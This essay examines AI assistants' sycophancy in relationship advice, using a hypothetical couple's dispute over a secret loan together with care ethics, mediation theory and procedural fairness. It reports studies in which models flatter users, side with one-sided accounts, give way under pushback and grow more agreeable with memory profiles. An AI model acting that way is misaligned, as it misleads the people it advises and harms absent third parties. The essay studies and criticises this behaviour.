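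Anthropic instead studied about 38,000 real conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. Only conversations about spirituality had a higher rate, at 38%. In one common pattern, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, although it had heard only the user's account. In another, it helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to. The 25% isn't comparable with Cheng and colleagues' 51%, because voters had judged everyone whose post was used in that study to be in the wrong, while many of Claude's users presumably had a reasonable case.

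Claude was also sycophantic more often when users pushed back, in 18% of those conversations compared with 9% of the others. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. This can explain only a little of the difference between relationships and other areas, because more frequent pushback on its own would give relationship conversations a sycophancy rate of about 11%. Either something else about these conversations makes Claude more agreeable, or pushback has a much stronger effect in them.

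Measurements from autumn 2026 suggest that the problem persists but may not be getting worse. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, but the imbalance hasn't grown since 2024. The messages were about economic decisions, so we can't tell from them how the same models would respond to Nadia.

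*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* is the most useful recent test for quarrels. The researchers gave posts that voters had condemned to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using both the consumer websites and the APIs for software developers. None of these is its company's newest model. Replies from the websites were generally more sycophantic, although the gap varied considerably and was reversed for DeepSeek on one measure. A review they cite found that 96% of 113 sycophancy studies relied mainly on APIs, so published figures may understate the sycophancy that ordinary users encounter.

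The wording of the tests may add to this. *SyPS* (2026), which measures how models react to social cues in a message, points out that tests with a single neutral wording may understate the risk because real users often express distress or a wish for validation, both of which appear in Nadia's message.

### Where the agreement comes from

Assistants tell people they are right partly because of how developers train them. People compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more replies like the chosen ones. If people tend to choose replies that agree with them, this training makes the model more likely to agree with its users.

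In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked three collections of such choices and found that this explanation is only partly right. The chosen reply was more often the more agreeable one, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

The results were less reassuring for mistaken claims about moral or interpersonal matters. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own messages, people preferred the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries to study diverse values, they preferred the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think that differences in how the projects collect choices may explain part of the contrast. It seems plausible that people want a fair answer when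 the quarrel is someone else's but a kind one when they are involved.

User ratings can have the same effect after release. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the AI that endorsed them, so a company that optimizes for high ratings and return visits could make its assistant more sycophantic without intending to. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably happened already. Conlon and Schwardmann are less worried, because their participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both could be right, since people may dislike disapproval without wanting unlimited flattery. Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that endorses people with one that disapproves of them, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a moderately agreeable chatbot with a very agreeable one.

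Developers also use AI models to grade replies during training, and the definitions of good qualities they give the grader can treat comfort as agreement. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for "supportiveness", the instructions rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalized those that "challenge the user's position". The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

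The researchers then trained a small model with instructions of this kind for 20 values, and separately with instructions favouring the opposite of each value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original instructions and 36.9% with the opposite ones. The gap was widest for supportiveness, at 6 percentage points. But the researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and values chosen at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. The experiment shows that careless definitions can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often this happens in commercial products.

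Memory is another possible cause. Many assistants now keep a summary of what they know about a user. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests with synthetic users, placing a short profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 students. When models were given a profile based on those conversations and answered requests for personal advice, excessive agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but did not change significantly for GPT 5.1.

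But *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* found that user profiles made replies to r/AmITheAsshole posts more validating and more hedged without changing how the replies assigned blame. The researchers had rewritten the posts in neutral language and paired them at random with invented users, which may have removed much of what makes a real history persuasive. If Nadia has been complaining about Owen's brother for months, an assistant that remembers her complaints has more background on the loan, but all of it comes from her.

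Hearing only one side would be a problem even for an assistant with no tendency to flatter. Nadia's account contains her reasons and few of Owen's, so a fair reading of it may still favour her. Anthropic gives the example of a model agreeing with a user that their partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only the user's side. The assistant has to ask for more information or sound less certain, because making it less friendly wouldn't fix this.

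### What developers can do about it

Anthropic tried to train Claude to withstand pushback. It identified the ways users had got Claude to give in, such as criticizing its first assessment or supplying large amounts of one-sided detail, and created fictional relationship conversations that used them. Claude wrote two replies to each conversation, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well the replies followed Anthropic's written principles.

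The company then tested its new models on real conversations, shared by users as feedback, in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Each new model had to continue the conversation as if it had written the earlier replies. This is a demanding test because Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6.

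In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer back and forth when the user objected. Opus 4.7 reassured the user that the texts themselves weren't clingy but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

Halving the rate is encouraging, but Anthropic says it can't tell how much the new training contributed, because other things also changed between the two models. The grader was also a Claude model, although staff checked a small share of its decisions. The test measures how well a model recovers from a bad start, not how often Opus 4.7 tells people what they want to hear in everyday use. If some of the conversations came from Opus 4.6, the way they were selected would also have biased the comparison against that model.

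Instructing a model to be objective can also help. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, an objective persona accepted the user's framing in 20% of replies, compared with 50% for the ordinary version. But the share of replies that validated the user also fell, from 78% to 50%, and some of the lost validation was probably legitimate comfort.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off in longer conversations. The researchers tested eight widely used models against a simulated user who pressed for a preferred answer over five messages, in situations that included intimate relationships, family and work. The models tended to give way, or to become cold and dismissive when told to put accuracy first. The researchers deliberately made the scenarios difficult, so the results are better evidence of how models fail than of how often they fail.

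Their scoring rules separate holding a position from acknowledging feelings, which gives the assistant a sensible way to handle Nadia's objections. Insistence or distress shouldn't change a well-supported position, but new evidence should. If she writes, "I need you to be on my side," the assistant can acknowledge how upset she is and still say that it doesn't know why Owen kept quiet. If she then pastes in a message from Owen to his brother saying, "Don't mention it to Nadia, she'd say no," the assistant should tell her that he seems to have hidden the loan on purpose.

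## Whether caring for someone rules out judging them

An assistant could avoid flattering Nadia without judging Owen. Even after she pastes in his message, it could stay warm, ask good questions and decline to say whether he wronged her. Some writers on care ethics seem to recommend this. Care ethics is an approach to morality that starts from how people look after one another, especially those who depend on them, and gives less importance to general rules. If care ethics forbids verdicts, the assistant has a moral reason to withhold one, however much it learns about the loan.

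### Jake, Amy and the stolen drug

Care ethics grew partly out of a dispute about how to measure moral development. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg gave people hypothetical dilemmas and ranked their reasoning higher the more it relied on universal principles. Girls scored lower than boys. Carol Gilligan argued in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that his scale scored a different kind of moral reasoning as immature.

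In *A Judicial Mediator's Perspective*, Klein (2005) recounts Gilligan's best-known example. A man called Heinz can't afford the drug that would save his wife's life, and two eleven-year-olds have to say whether he should steal it. Jake treats the question as "a math problem with humans" and says Heinz should steal the drug, because a life is worth more than money. Amy says he shouldn't, because he might go to jail and then be unable to get more of it if his wife fell ill again. She thinks Heinz and the druggist should talk and find another way for him to pay.

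Gilligan saw two moral perspectives here. Jake reasons from justice, where separate people have rights that can conflict and a principle decides between them. Amy reasons from care, which treats people as connected and tries to preserve their relationships. Amy still judges. She says that Heinz shouldn't steal and that his wife shouldn't die either, and she rejects the assumption that those are the only two possibilities. Someone who reasoned like her about the £2,000 might say that Owen should have told Nadia, then ask how the couple could get the money back without ruining his brother.

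Gilligan found that most people use both the care and justice perspectives. Among those who strongly favoured one, the women split about evenly, while nearly all the men chose justice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* reports critics' objections that her samples were too narrow and that wider ones give less clear-cut results. But the value of care in responding to a quarrel doesn't depend on which sex prefers it.

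Gilligan also thought that nobody can see a problem from both perspectives at once, because each organizes it differently. Held (2006) points out in *The Ethics of Care* that this doesn't tell us which perspective to follow when they conflict.

### The argument that care forbids verdicts

The most useful source for an argument against judging is Noddings (1984), in *Caring*. She describes a carer as someone who attends closely to another person until her own purposes give way to that person's needs. Discussing how to support a woman who is deciding whether to have an abortion, she writes, "The one under her gaze is under her support and not her judgment." From ideas like hers, one can build an argument that the assistant should only comfort Nadia:

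1. A good response meets the need of the person who is present.
2. A distressed person needs someone to receive her, not to assess her.
3. A verdict puts a rule between two people who need to deal with each other directly.

Noddings doesn't make the argument in this form, and the sentence about support and judgment is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Just before that sentence, she imagines the carer daring to say "I think you should do X" and adding "Can I help you?" So this carer does give her opinion, and the offer of help makes it supportive.

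Noddings is also more accepting of moral judgment elsewhere in the book. She says carers are mainly interested in making people more morally perceptive, but the words "right" and "wrong" can be useful. A carer holds back her judgment until she has heard the "whole story". A court may punish a thief, but nobody should condemn him morally before knowing why he stole. She even expects an ethic of caring to be stricter in its judgments than other kinds of ethics, though more supportive afterwards.

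Her hardest example is a woman who kills her husband in his sleep. A carer would normally judge this wrong, but revises that judgment after learning that the husband abused his wife and children, that the woman lived in fear, and that she had already tried to solve the problem legally. The carer now finds that the woman acted ethically, although the killing severely limits the kind of person she can hope to be.

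Noddings sets conditions on judging but does not ban it. Nadia's assistant fails the main condition because it hasn't heard from Owen, and that is a good reason to hold back. But the reason weakens as the assistant learns more facts, and Owen's message to his brother is a fairly important one.

### What Nadia needs, and what Owen needs

The first premise is that a good response meets the need of the person present. That need may differ from what the person wants. Nadia may want to hear that she is entirely right, but need to know whether she has misread something before she confronts Owen at breakfast.

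According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Joan Tronto divides good care into four elements. Attentiveness means noticing the need, and responsibility means being willing to do something about it. Competence means giving help that is good and successful. Responsiveness means considering the other person's position as that person sees it, and staying alert to how care can become abusive. An assistant might be very attentive to Nadia's distress and still lack competence. If it calms her down but leaves her with a false belief about what Owen did, her conversation with him the next morning will go worse.

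It is risky for an assistant to decide that it knows what Nadia needs better than she does. Nelsen (2009) argues that a carer who infers that someone has a need, and keeps acting on it although the person keeps rejecting it, seems to have left the caring relationship. This applies to pushy comfort as much as to pushy advice. If Nadia asks a third time whether Owen betrayed her and the assistant again asks how she is feeling, it is imposing a need that she has rejected. It should at least tell her why it isn't answering.

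The reply will affect Owen even though he isn't present. In one of Noddings's examples, a boy asks his mother whether he may steal from a rich person to make someone happy. She tells him that once he uses one person to please another, he has to care about both. An assistant that condemns Owen to make Nadia feel better is similarly using him to please her. Noddings later adds, in *Complexity in Caring and Empathy* (2010), that a carer must sometimes explain why a need should go unmet for the sake of others in the "web of care".

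Nadia lives with Owen, and how well her life goes depends on how things go with him. Held describes people in caring relationships as acting for "self-and-other together", so an assistant can hardly look after Nadia's interests while being careless about Owen's. A defender of the premise could reply that the assistant has no relationship with Owen, and that Noddings herself thinks we owe more to people who can respond to us. This reply would be stronger if Owen were a stranger to Nadia. If she has already decided to leave him, their interests overlap less, but a false accusation could still harm him.

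Empathy is an unreliable guide here. The philosopher Michael Slote equates care with an empathic motive. According to Noddings, he argues that distance matters morally because it affects how strongly we empathize. But an adviser that followed its strongest empathy would side with whoever was typing. Noddings thinks that attention usually comes first and empathy follows. This gives Owen some protection, because people can choose to pay attention to someone they don't yet feel anything for.

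### Receiving, assessing and ruling

The premise that a distressed person needs someone to receive her is most convincing in the first few minutes. In a passage reprinted in the textbook chapter *Feminist Ethics*, Noddings distinguishes receiving someone from putting yourself in their shoes, which she regards as a kind of projection. An assistant that reasons "most people would be furious about the money" is projecting. Nadia may be very upset about the silence and hardly mind the money, and the assistant can find this out only by letting her say so.

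But the premise's other claim, that she doesn't need assessment, is harder to defend. In the experiments on comfort described earlier, help with rethinking did more than empathy to make people less upset, which counts against the idea that receiving her is enough. She has also asked for an assessment of herself, and it might comfort her to hear that being hurt by a secret loan is reasonable.

Listening openly to someone and judging her may not be separate activities. Hearing the abused wife's story led the carer to a different and better judgment.

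The third premise draws on Noddings's distrust of rules. She argues that every principle has exceptions, and that people who think they hold a principle others lack can become dangerously self-righteous. Nadia could become self-righteous in this way. If the assistant tells her that joint owners have a right to be consulted, she may approach Owen as someone whose rights he has violated, and he may respond by defending himself. Held likewise warns that treating friends and family as if they had made a self-interested bargain undermines trust.

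A verdict can rest on the details of a case rather than on a general rule, though. "He thought you'd say no, and he used your shared money anyway" depends on what happened between these two people. A rule can also make life together easier without coming between people. If Nadia and Owen agree never to lend more than £200 without asking each other, they may avoid repeating this quarrel.

Perhaps the main danger is that one person will use the assistant's judgment against the other. If Nadia says, "Even the AI thinks you betrayed me," Owen has to answer a judgment made without hearing his side. Noddings objects to school grades for a similar reason. She thinks a teacher can evaluate a student's work frankly for the student's benefit, but a grade is a report to outsiders and turns the student into an object. She would prefer that external examiners do any necessary grading.

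By analogy, the assistant could be quite frank with Nadia about her reading Owen's messages, because she can use its opinion to decide what to do next. It should be slower to write a summary of Owen's faults that she could forward to her sister. The analogy is imperfect because Nadia decides who sees the reply, while a student usually can't control who sees a grade. Still, a judgment that helps her think about her own conduct does less damage than one she can show to others as proof.

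### When comfort keeps an unfair arrangement going

Some feminist philosophers have sharply criticised care ethics. Claudia Card and others argued that women do most of the caring, often to their own economic disadvantage, and that praising care without asking who cares for whom can make exploitation look like virtue. Sarah Lucia Hoagland warned against using a mother's care for her child as a model for all caring relationships. Marilyn Friedman worried that without a broader sense of justice, care would permit favouritism towards family and friends. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes all three objections.

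Suppose this is Owen's third secret loan to his brother. Each time, he has apologized and Nadia has worked extra shifts to rebuild the savings. If the assistant comforts her skilfully after every loan, it helps her put up with an arrangement she might otherwise have ended, which is Card's concern on a small scale. If the assistant also treats Nadia as a mother treats a small child, it will decide for itself how much truth she can bear, the sort of thing that worried Hoagland. Friedman's point applies to Owen, who appeals to care at Nadia's expense when he says "He's my brother."

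Noddings has a partial answer, because she doesn't want carers to sacrifice themselves. She says that a carer needs no special justification for looking after herself, and that someone who finds herself caring bitterly and grudgingly should withdraw for a while. But Nadia would first have to notice her own bitterness. People can get used to unfairness, and she may have concluded that she is bad at saving. To help her see the pattern, someone may have to tell her that one person makes the loans while the other covers the shortfall, and that this is unfair.

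Held accepts much of the criticism. She writes that justice is "badly needed in the family", for example to share housework more equally and to protect people from violence. (Susan Moller Okin had argued at length for justice within families in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* in 1989.) Held therefore rejects the idea that justice belongs to public life and care to the home. She once thought of justice as the minimum everyone is entitled to and care as what people do beyond it. She abandoned that view partly because some care is also a necessary minimum, such as the care an infant needs.

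Held now treats care as the wider framework within which people can and should demand justice. She argues that families have long survived with much care and little justice, whereas nobody would survive childhood without care. This is a good argument that care is more basic, but it doesn't show that care should take priority whenever the two conflict, and Held accepts that justice may take priority in some limited areas. So an assistant can't infer from the importance of care that it must never judge. Held also insists that care itself needs moral evaluation, which requires making judgments, because too much empathy can lead to wrongful self-denial and kindness can turn into control.

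### Judging by the best motive the facts allow

Noddings describes a way of judging people that fits within care and calls it confirmation. To confirm someone is to credit him with the best motive that is consistent with reality. A person usually acts from several motives at once. The carer looks clearly at what he did, picks out the best of the motives behind it and shows him a better version of himself that he could realistically become. Praising him for qualities he doesn't have, or has no wish to develop, isn't confirmation.

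The assistant could tell Nadia, "Owen may have wanted to help his brother and dreaded an argument with you. He still lent money that belonged to you both and kept it from you." About her own part, it could say, "You probably looked because something already felt wrong. It was still his private conversation." Both replies are generous about the motive but don't excuse the act. A sycophantic reply would use the good motive to approve of the act, for example by telling Nadia she was right to look because she values honesty.

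An assistant is much better placed to confirm Nadia than Owen, because she can correct it if it gets her motives wrong. Noddings says that she can't confirm a child without talking and working with him, and the assistant has done neither with Owen. The sentence about him therefore needs the word "may", to show that its kind explanation is a guess.

Confirming a sympathetic motive can also be dangerous. Imagine that Owen checks Nadia's phone every day and tells her which friends she may see. He may be doing this because he is afraid of losing her. But if the assistant begins with his fear, it makes his control sound like devotion. In a case like this, it should talk about what he is doing and whether she is safe, and it may not need to discuss his motives.

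Noddings borrows another example from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch. A woman has a low opinion of her daughter-in-law, suspects that her own snobbery and jealousy are partly responsible, and decides to look again without anyone telling her she has been unfair. An assistant could encourage Nadia to do the same by asking whether she has ever liked Owen's brother and whether her feelings about him affect how she sees the loan. These questions would be useful while Owen's reasons are unclear. If he has already admitted that he hid the loan because she would have refused, they would mainly shift attention from his conduct to her attitude.

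### Mediators who are supposed to care and stay impartial

Mediators face a version of this problem when they try to be warm to two people who are blaming each other. Karen Klein, a federal magistrate judge who had mediated hundreds of civil cases, connects Gilligan's care perspective with facilitative mediation, in which the mediator gives no opinion on the merits. Amy had proposed that Heinz and the druggist talk, and Klein sees facilitative mediation as a way to arrange such a talk. She acknowledges that no empirical studies link the growth of mediation to the growing number of women lawyers, and that she relies on her own impressions and those of other commentators.

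In practice, though, Klein says that judges tend to start by facilitating and then, if the parties approach an impasse, say what they think of the case. This suggests that mediators in her tradition don't think that eventually giving an opinion betrays the people they have been listening to. Klein also observes that the parties usually want to hear the judge's evaluation, or say they do, but only if it is favourable. The same is probably true of many people who ask an assistant whether they are overreacting.

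Zamir (2011) is more critical in *The Disempowering Relationship Between Mediator Neutrality and Judicial Impartiality*, arguing that the neutrality mediators claim combines two competing ethics. An ethic of impartiality requires them to stay detached from the content of the dispute, while an ethic of care requires a personal relationship with each side, with empathy and support. Zamir thinks the combination produces only a thin kind of procedural fairness and leaves any inequality between the parties unchanged. If Owen earns twice as much as Nadia and is used to making the decisions about money, a mediator who is equally kind to both and stays out of the substance of their dispute will probably not change that imbalance.

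Zamir proposes "equal partiality" instead. The mediator sees events from each person's point of view in turn, helps each understand the other's, and actively helps compose a new account of what happened. Mulcahy (2001), in *The possibilities and desirability of mediator neutrality*, had already used a study of community mediation to question whether mediators could or should be neutral.

Equal partiality is attractive when an assistant is talking to both Nadia and Owen. It could explain why the secrecy hurt her and why he felt he couldn't refuse his brother, and each would hear it take the other's side. When Nadia writes alone, the assistant has to imagine Owen's side, so it can't be equally partial to both. If they consult separate assistants, each assistant may favor its own user, and neither Nadia nor Owen has to listen to the other's case.

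People can also use the language of care to win. *Moral Reasoning in Interactional Context* (1996) analysed nine videotaped mediation hearings using Gilligan's two kinds of argument, care and justice. Participants sometimes used both in the same hearing, often in response to what someone else had just said. They switched between them to challenge or support a position, to bridge a gap between the two sides, or to return to another topic. Mediators strongly influenced which kind of argument the participants accepted. Nine hearings are too few to show how common this is, but most people who have quarrelled at home will recognize it.

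Nadia might say that Owen broke an agreement, which is an argument from justice. When he brings up the messages, she might say that she was frightened for the relationship, which is an argument from care. Owen can do the reverse, defending the loan as loyalty to his brother and criticizing her for violating his privacy. Both may be sincere. An assistant that avoids the language of rights and discusses only feelings and relationships still influences the dispute, because it makes Owen's defence of the loan easier to express and Nadia's complaint about it harder.

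### Whether an assistant can care, and whether it matters

All of this assumes that an assistant can care for Nadia, or at least do something similar enough for the same ethics to apply. Whether it can depends on the definition of care, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several. Daniel Engster defines care as a practice of helping people to meet vital needs, develop basic abilities and avoid unnecessary suffering, and doesn't require affection. On his definition, an assistant that helps Nadia to calm down and plan a difficult conversation arguably cares for her. Diemut Bubeck doesn't require emotional attachment either, but she requires face-to-face interaction and a need that the person can't meet herself, so she would probably call the assistant's help a service rather than care.

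Slote's definition requires an empathic motive, and it is unclear whether an AI model has one. Noddings goes further and requires the carer's own motives to give way to the other person's needs. She also denies that institutions can care, because they can only state in general terms what caring people would want done. A company's guidelines for an assistant with millions of users fit that description fairly well, but the assistant's reply to Nadia is specifically about her and Owen.

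Neither answer gives the assistant a strong reason to avoid verdicts. If it can't care, it has no caring relationship with Nadia that a verdict could damage. If caring acts are enough, Tronto's requirement of competence applies, and helping Nadia competently includes getting the facts about Owen right.

The answer matters more for how the assistant talks about itself. It shouldn't say "I only want what's best for you" to make a criticism easier to accept, because Nadia may think it has a loyalty to her that it doesn't. Noddings thinks people whose natural sympathy fails should still treat others as if they felt it, so acting kindly without feeling much isn't dishonest. But she is describing people committed to being caring, and an assistant that claims such a commitment is doing something different from behaving well.

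Criticism also works differently within a relationship. Noddings discusses Slote's advice that adults raising a child ask the child to consider how someone else feels and whether the child is partly responsible. She thinks this is likely to work if the child loves or admires the adult, but may only cause sulking if the child doesn't know or like them. Nadia is an adult, but she might react similarly if an assistant asked how Owen will feel when he learns that she read his messages. A friend who asked her that could also help her deal with the answer in the days afterwards.

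The assistant can't count on such a bond, so it should explain its reasons and follow a criticism with practical help, such as working out with her how to tell Owen what she did. It has one advantage over the friend, who may keep quiet for fear of losing her. But the company behind the assistant could lose a customer, which may make the assistant hold back too.

### How much weight models give to close relationships

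People tend to judge an act differently when it involves someone close to them. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested whether language models do the same. They took 302 dilemmas in which someone must follow or break a moral rule, such as "Do not kill", and rewrote them in up to three ways. One version spelled out the good consequences of breaking the rule, another described the suffering vividly, and a third replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. They gave the dilemmas to 22 models and asked 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas.

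All three changes made people more willing to break the rule. Closeness had the largest effect, at 12.2 percentage points, followed by vivid suffering at 10.5 and stated consequences at 8.3. Nearly all the models also moved towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 points, but on average they responded most to consequences and least to closeness. Exceptions included Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was more sensitive to emotion and relationships. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas didn't necessarily shift its answers on the same dilemmas as they did, so a developer can't infer one kind of agreement from the other.

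The human survey was small, and the models chose between two actions in dilemmas that often involved killing or breaking the law, which are quite different from a dispute over a couple's savings. But the difference between models and people could matter to Owen, whose best defence is that he did it for his brother. A model that gives family ties less weight than most people do might judge him more harshly than the couple's friends would. That wouldn't make the model wrong, since Friedman's worry about favouritism applies to brothers too. Sauter and Schirmer could also make models more or less sensitive to such details by adjusting their internal activity, so developers have some control over how much weight a model gives to family ties.

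## What a fair verdict requires

An assistant that cares for Nadia may still judge Owen, but it has to do so fairly. A correct verdict can still be unfair. In Seneca's *Medea*, Medea tells the king that anyone who decides a case without hearing the other side has acted unjustly, even if the decision is just. If the assistant tells Nadia that Owen wronged her and happens to be right, Owen can still complain that nobody asked for his side.

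English law treats a hearing as part of "natural justice", the minimum fairness that decision-makers owe to the people their decisions affect. In 1723 the Court of King's Bench ordered Cambridge University to restore the scholar Richard Bentley's degrees because the university had taken them away without hearing him. One judge said that even God let Adam defend himself before expelling him from Eden.

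### Six conditions

To reach a fair verdict on a quarrel, someone with the authority to decide has to hear both sides, establish the facts, apply a standard the parties accept, give reasons, and let the parties contest the result.

Hearing both sides brings out facts that one side omitted and makes people more willing to accept a decision against them. In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker staged mock disputes in which either the two sides presented their own cases or the decision-maker ran the investigation. People generally thought the first procedure fairer, even when they lost. Thibaut and Walker concluded that people will give up control over the decision if they keep control over how they put their case. The psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He found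 that their view of the authorities depended more on being treated fairly than on getting the result they wanted. They cared about having a say, being respected, and whether the decision-maker seemed neutral and well-meaning.

Going by this research, the process will probably seem fair to Nadia, because she can write as much as she likes and gets a courteous, detailed answer. But Owen has had no say in it. The better the assistant comforts Nadia, the fairer its verdict on him may seem to her.

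Courts sometimes act on one person's word. In England, a judge can order someone to stop harassing or threatening a partner before hearing the accused person's side, if waiting would be dangerous. But the order is provisional, the accused person soon gets a chance to answer, and applicants must disclose facts that weaken their own case. An assistant can take similar precautions by asking Nadia what Owen would say and which facts help him, calling its answer provisional, and telling her what would change it.

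The facts of a quarrel include what people did and what they intended, and a bank statement can show only what they did. The standard for judging their actions can be even harder to establish. "Couples should consult each other about large sums" seems obvious to some people and controlling to others, and in some families refusing to help a brother in trouble would be the worse offence. If Nadia and Owen never agreed on what the savings were for, the assistant has to supply its own standard and should admit this.

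Authority to decide a dispute comes from an institution, such as a court, or from the consent of both parties, as in arbitration. Nadia can't consent on Owen's behalf. The decision-maker also shouldn't have a stake in the result. In 1852 the House of Lords set aside a ruling that Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, had made in favour of a canal company, because he owned shares in it. Nobody supposed that the shares had influenced him. The company behind Nadia's assistant has no stake in who gets the £2,000, but it benefits if she keeps using its product.

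An assistant can explain its verdict and let people object with almost no extra effort. Saying "Owen was wrong, because the savings belong to you both and he didn't ask" instead of just "Owen was wrong" gives Owen reasons he can answer.

| Condition | Nadia writes alone | They share one conversation | Each consults a separate assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing both sides | No, though the assistant can ask what Owen would say | Yes, if both can speak freely | No, each assistant hears one side |
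| Establishing the facts | Only from what she supplies | From what they agree on and what either supplies | Each assistant may have different documents |
| A standard both accept | Only if she can show what they had agreed | They can settle one first | Each assistant may apply its own |
| Authority to decide | Only to advise her | Yes, if both ask for a ruling | Only to advise its own user |
| Giving reasons | Yes, to her | Yes, to both | Yes, but each partner sees only one set |
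| A chance to contest | Nadia has one, Owen doesn't unless she shows him the reply | Both have one | Each can contest only the reply they receive |

A shared conversation can meet all six conditions, unless one partner is afraid of the other. When Nadia writes alone, the assistant can explain its reasons to her and let her object, but it can only partly meet the other conditions.

These are standards for courts, though, whose rulings are binding. An assistant's opinion binds nobody, and friends often judge absent partners without any formal process. It seems reasonable to require less support for a smaller claim, and the assistant can choose which claim to make. For example, "He should have told you" needs less support than "He's a liar".

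### How much Nadia's story proves

A rough calculation shows how little a one-sided account can establish. All the figures here are invented. Leave aside the message to Owen's brother from earlier, and suppose the assistant starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that Owen bears most of the blame. If he does, Nadia will tell a story that blames him in 95% of cases. If he doesn't, she will still tell one in 80% of cases, because people usually see a quarrel from their own side. Once she has told it, the chance that he bears most of the blame is:

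(0.50 × 0.95) ÷ (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54

She may be completely honest, but her story raises the figure only to about 54% because she would probably have told it either way.

Nadia then pastes in a written agreement that neither of them spends over £500 without asking. Suppose such evidence turns up in 70% of the cases where Owen bears most of the blame and 20% of those where he doesn't, perhaps because the couple have both ignored the agreement for years. Nadia's story multiplied the odds that Owen is mostly to blame by 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19, and the agreement multiplies them by 0.70 ÷ 0.20, or 3.5. Even odds become about 4.2 to 1, which is a chance of about 81% that Owen is mostly to blame, not a finding that he deserves 81% of the blame. Whether that chance is high enough for a verdict depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

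Multiplying the two figures assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. The agreement must be equally likely to turn up whether or not Nadia tells a story that blames Owen, both among cases where he bears most of the blame and among cases where he doesn't. This is only roughly true, since someone who blames her partner will search harder for proof. The assumption is badly wrong for repetition. If Nadia tells the same story ten times in an evening and the assistant counts each telling as new evidence, it will reach 85% without learning anything new, a higher figure than it got from her story and the written agreement together.

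Hearing from Owen could change the figure far more. Suppose he produces a text from last year in which Nadia wrote, "Family emergencies don't count." If a text like that turns up in 5% of the cases where he bears most of the blame and 30% of those where he doesn't, the chance that he does falls from 81% to 41%. But if he only tells his own assistant an equally one-sided story, that assistant should move from 50% to about 46%. If they have only these stories, both assistants should be very unsure, and neither has grounds to tell its user that they are clearly in the right.

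### Judging Owen or judging an "if"

To support a verdict on Owen as a person, such as "Owen is dishonest about money," the assistant would need to know how he has behaved over several years, why, and what he says about it. Nadia's account of one loan isn't enough. His history matters less to a verdict on one act, such as "Owen was wrong to make this loan without asking," but the assistant would still need to know what the couple had agreed and what he told her.

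The assistant can claim less by making the verdict conditional, as in "If you had agreed on a limit, he broke it." It then needs a clear standard and a condition the couple can check, but it doesn't have to know Owen's motives or decide what kind of partner he is. It does need to be careful about what the condition leaves out. Owen might say that a loan isn't spending, or that Nadia bought a £700 bicycle in March without asking and neither of them mentioned the limit. A better version would be, "If the limit covered loans and you were both still keeping to it, he broke it."

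Conditional verdicts are also easier to contest. Owen can dispute whether he and Nadia were still keeping to the limit without defending his character. If he asks his own assistant, it can give him the same answer, "If you had agreed on a limit, you broke it," without knowing that Nadia has asked too. The couple would then have one question to settle instead of two opposing rulings.

A conditional verdict can be abused to suggest a motive for which there is no evidence, as in "If he hid it to humiliate you, that was cruel." Nadia may also remember "he broke it" and forget the "if", particularly when she is angry. The assistant can make this less likely by ending with the condition, phrased as a question for her to ask Owen: "Did you both think the limit still applied?"

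### How models' verdicts go wrong

A fair judge reaches the same verdict whichever side tells the story. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a set of tests that measure how far models protect a user's self-image. A later version added a both-sides check like the one described earlier, using quarrels in which Reddit voters had cleared the person who posted. Models cleared both people in 48% of cases.

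*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* repeats this check with 1,000 pairs and more recent models. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went to a sports bar without making dinner. The mother's version describes a much-needed night out with her coworkers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both sides in 43% of pairs on DeepSeek's website but in 82.3% through the API. The models had to answer with one of two labels and no explanation, so they couldn't say "you both have a point" or give a conditional verdict. They may be more consistent when they can write a full reply.

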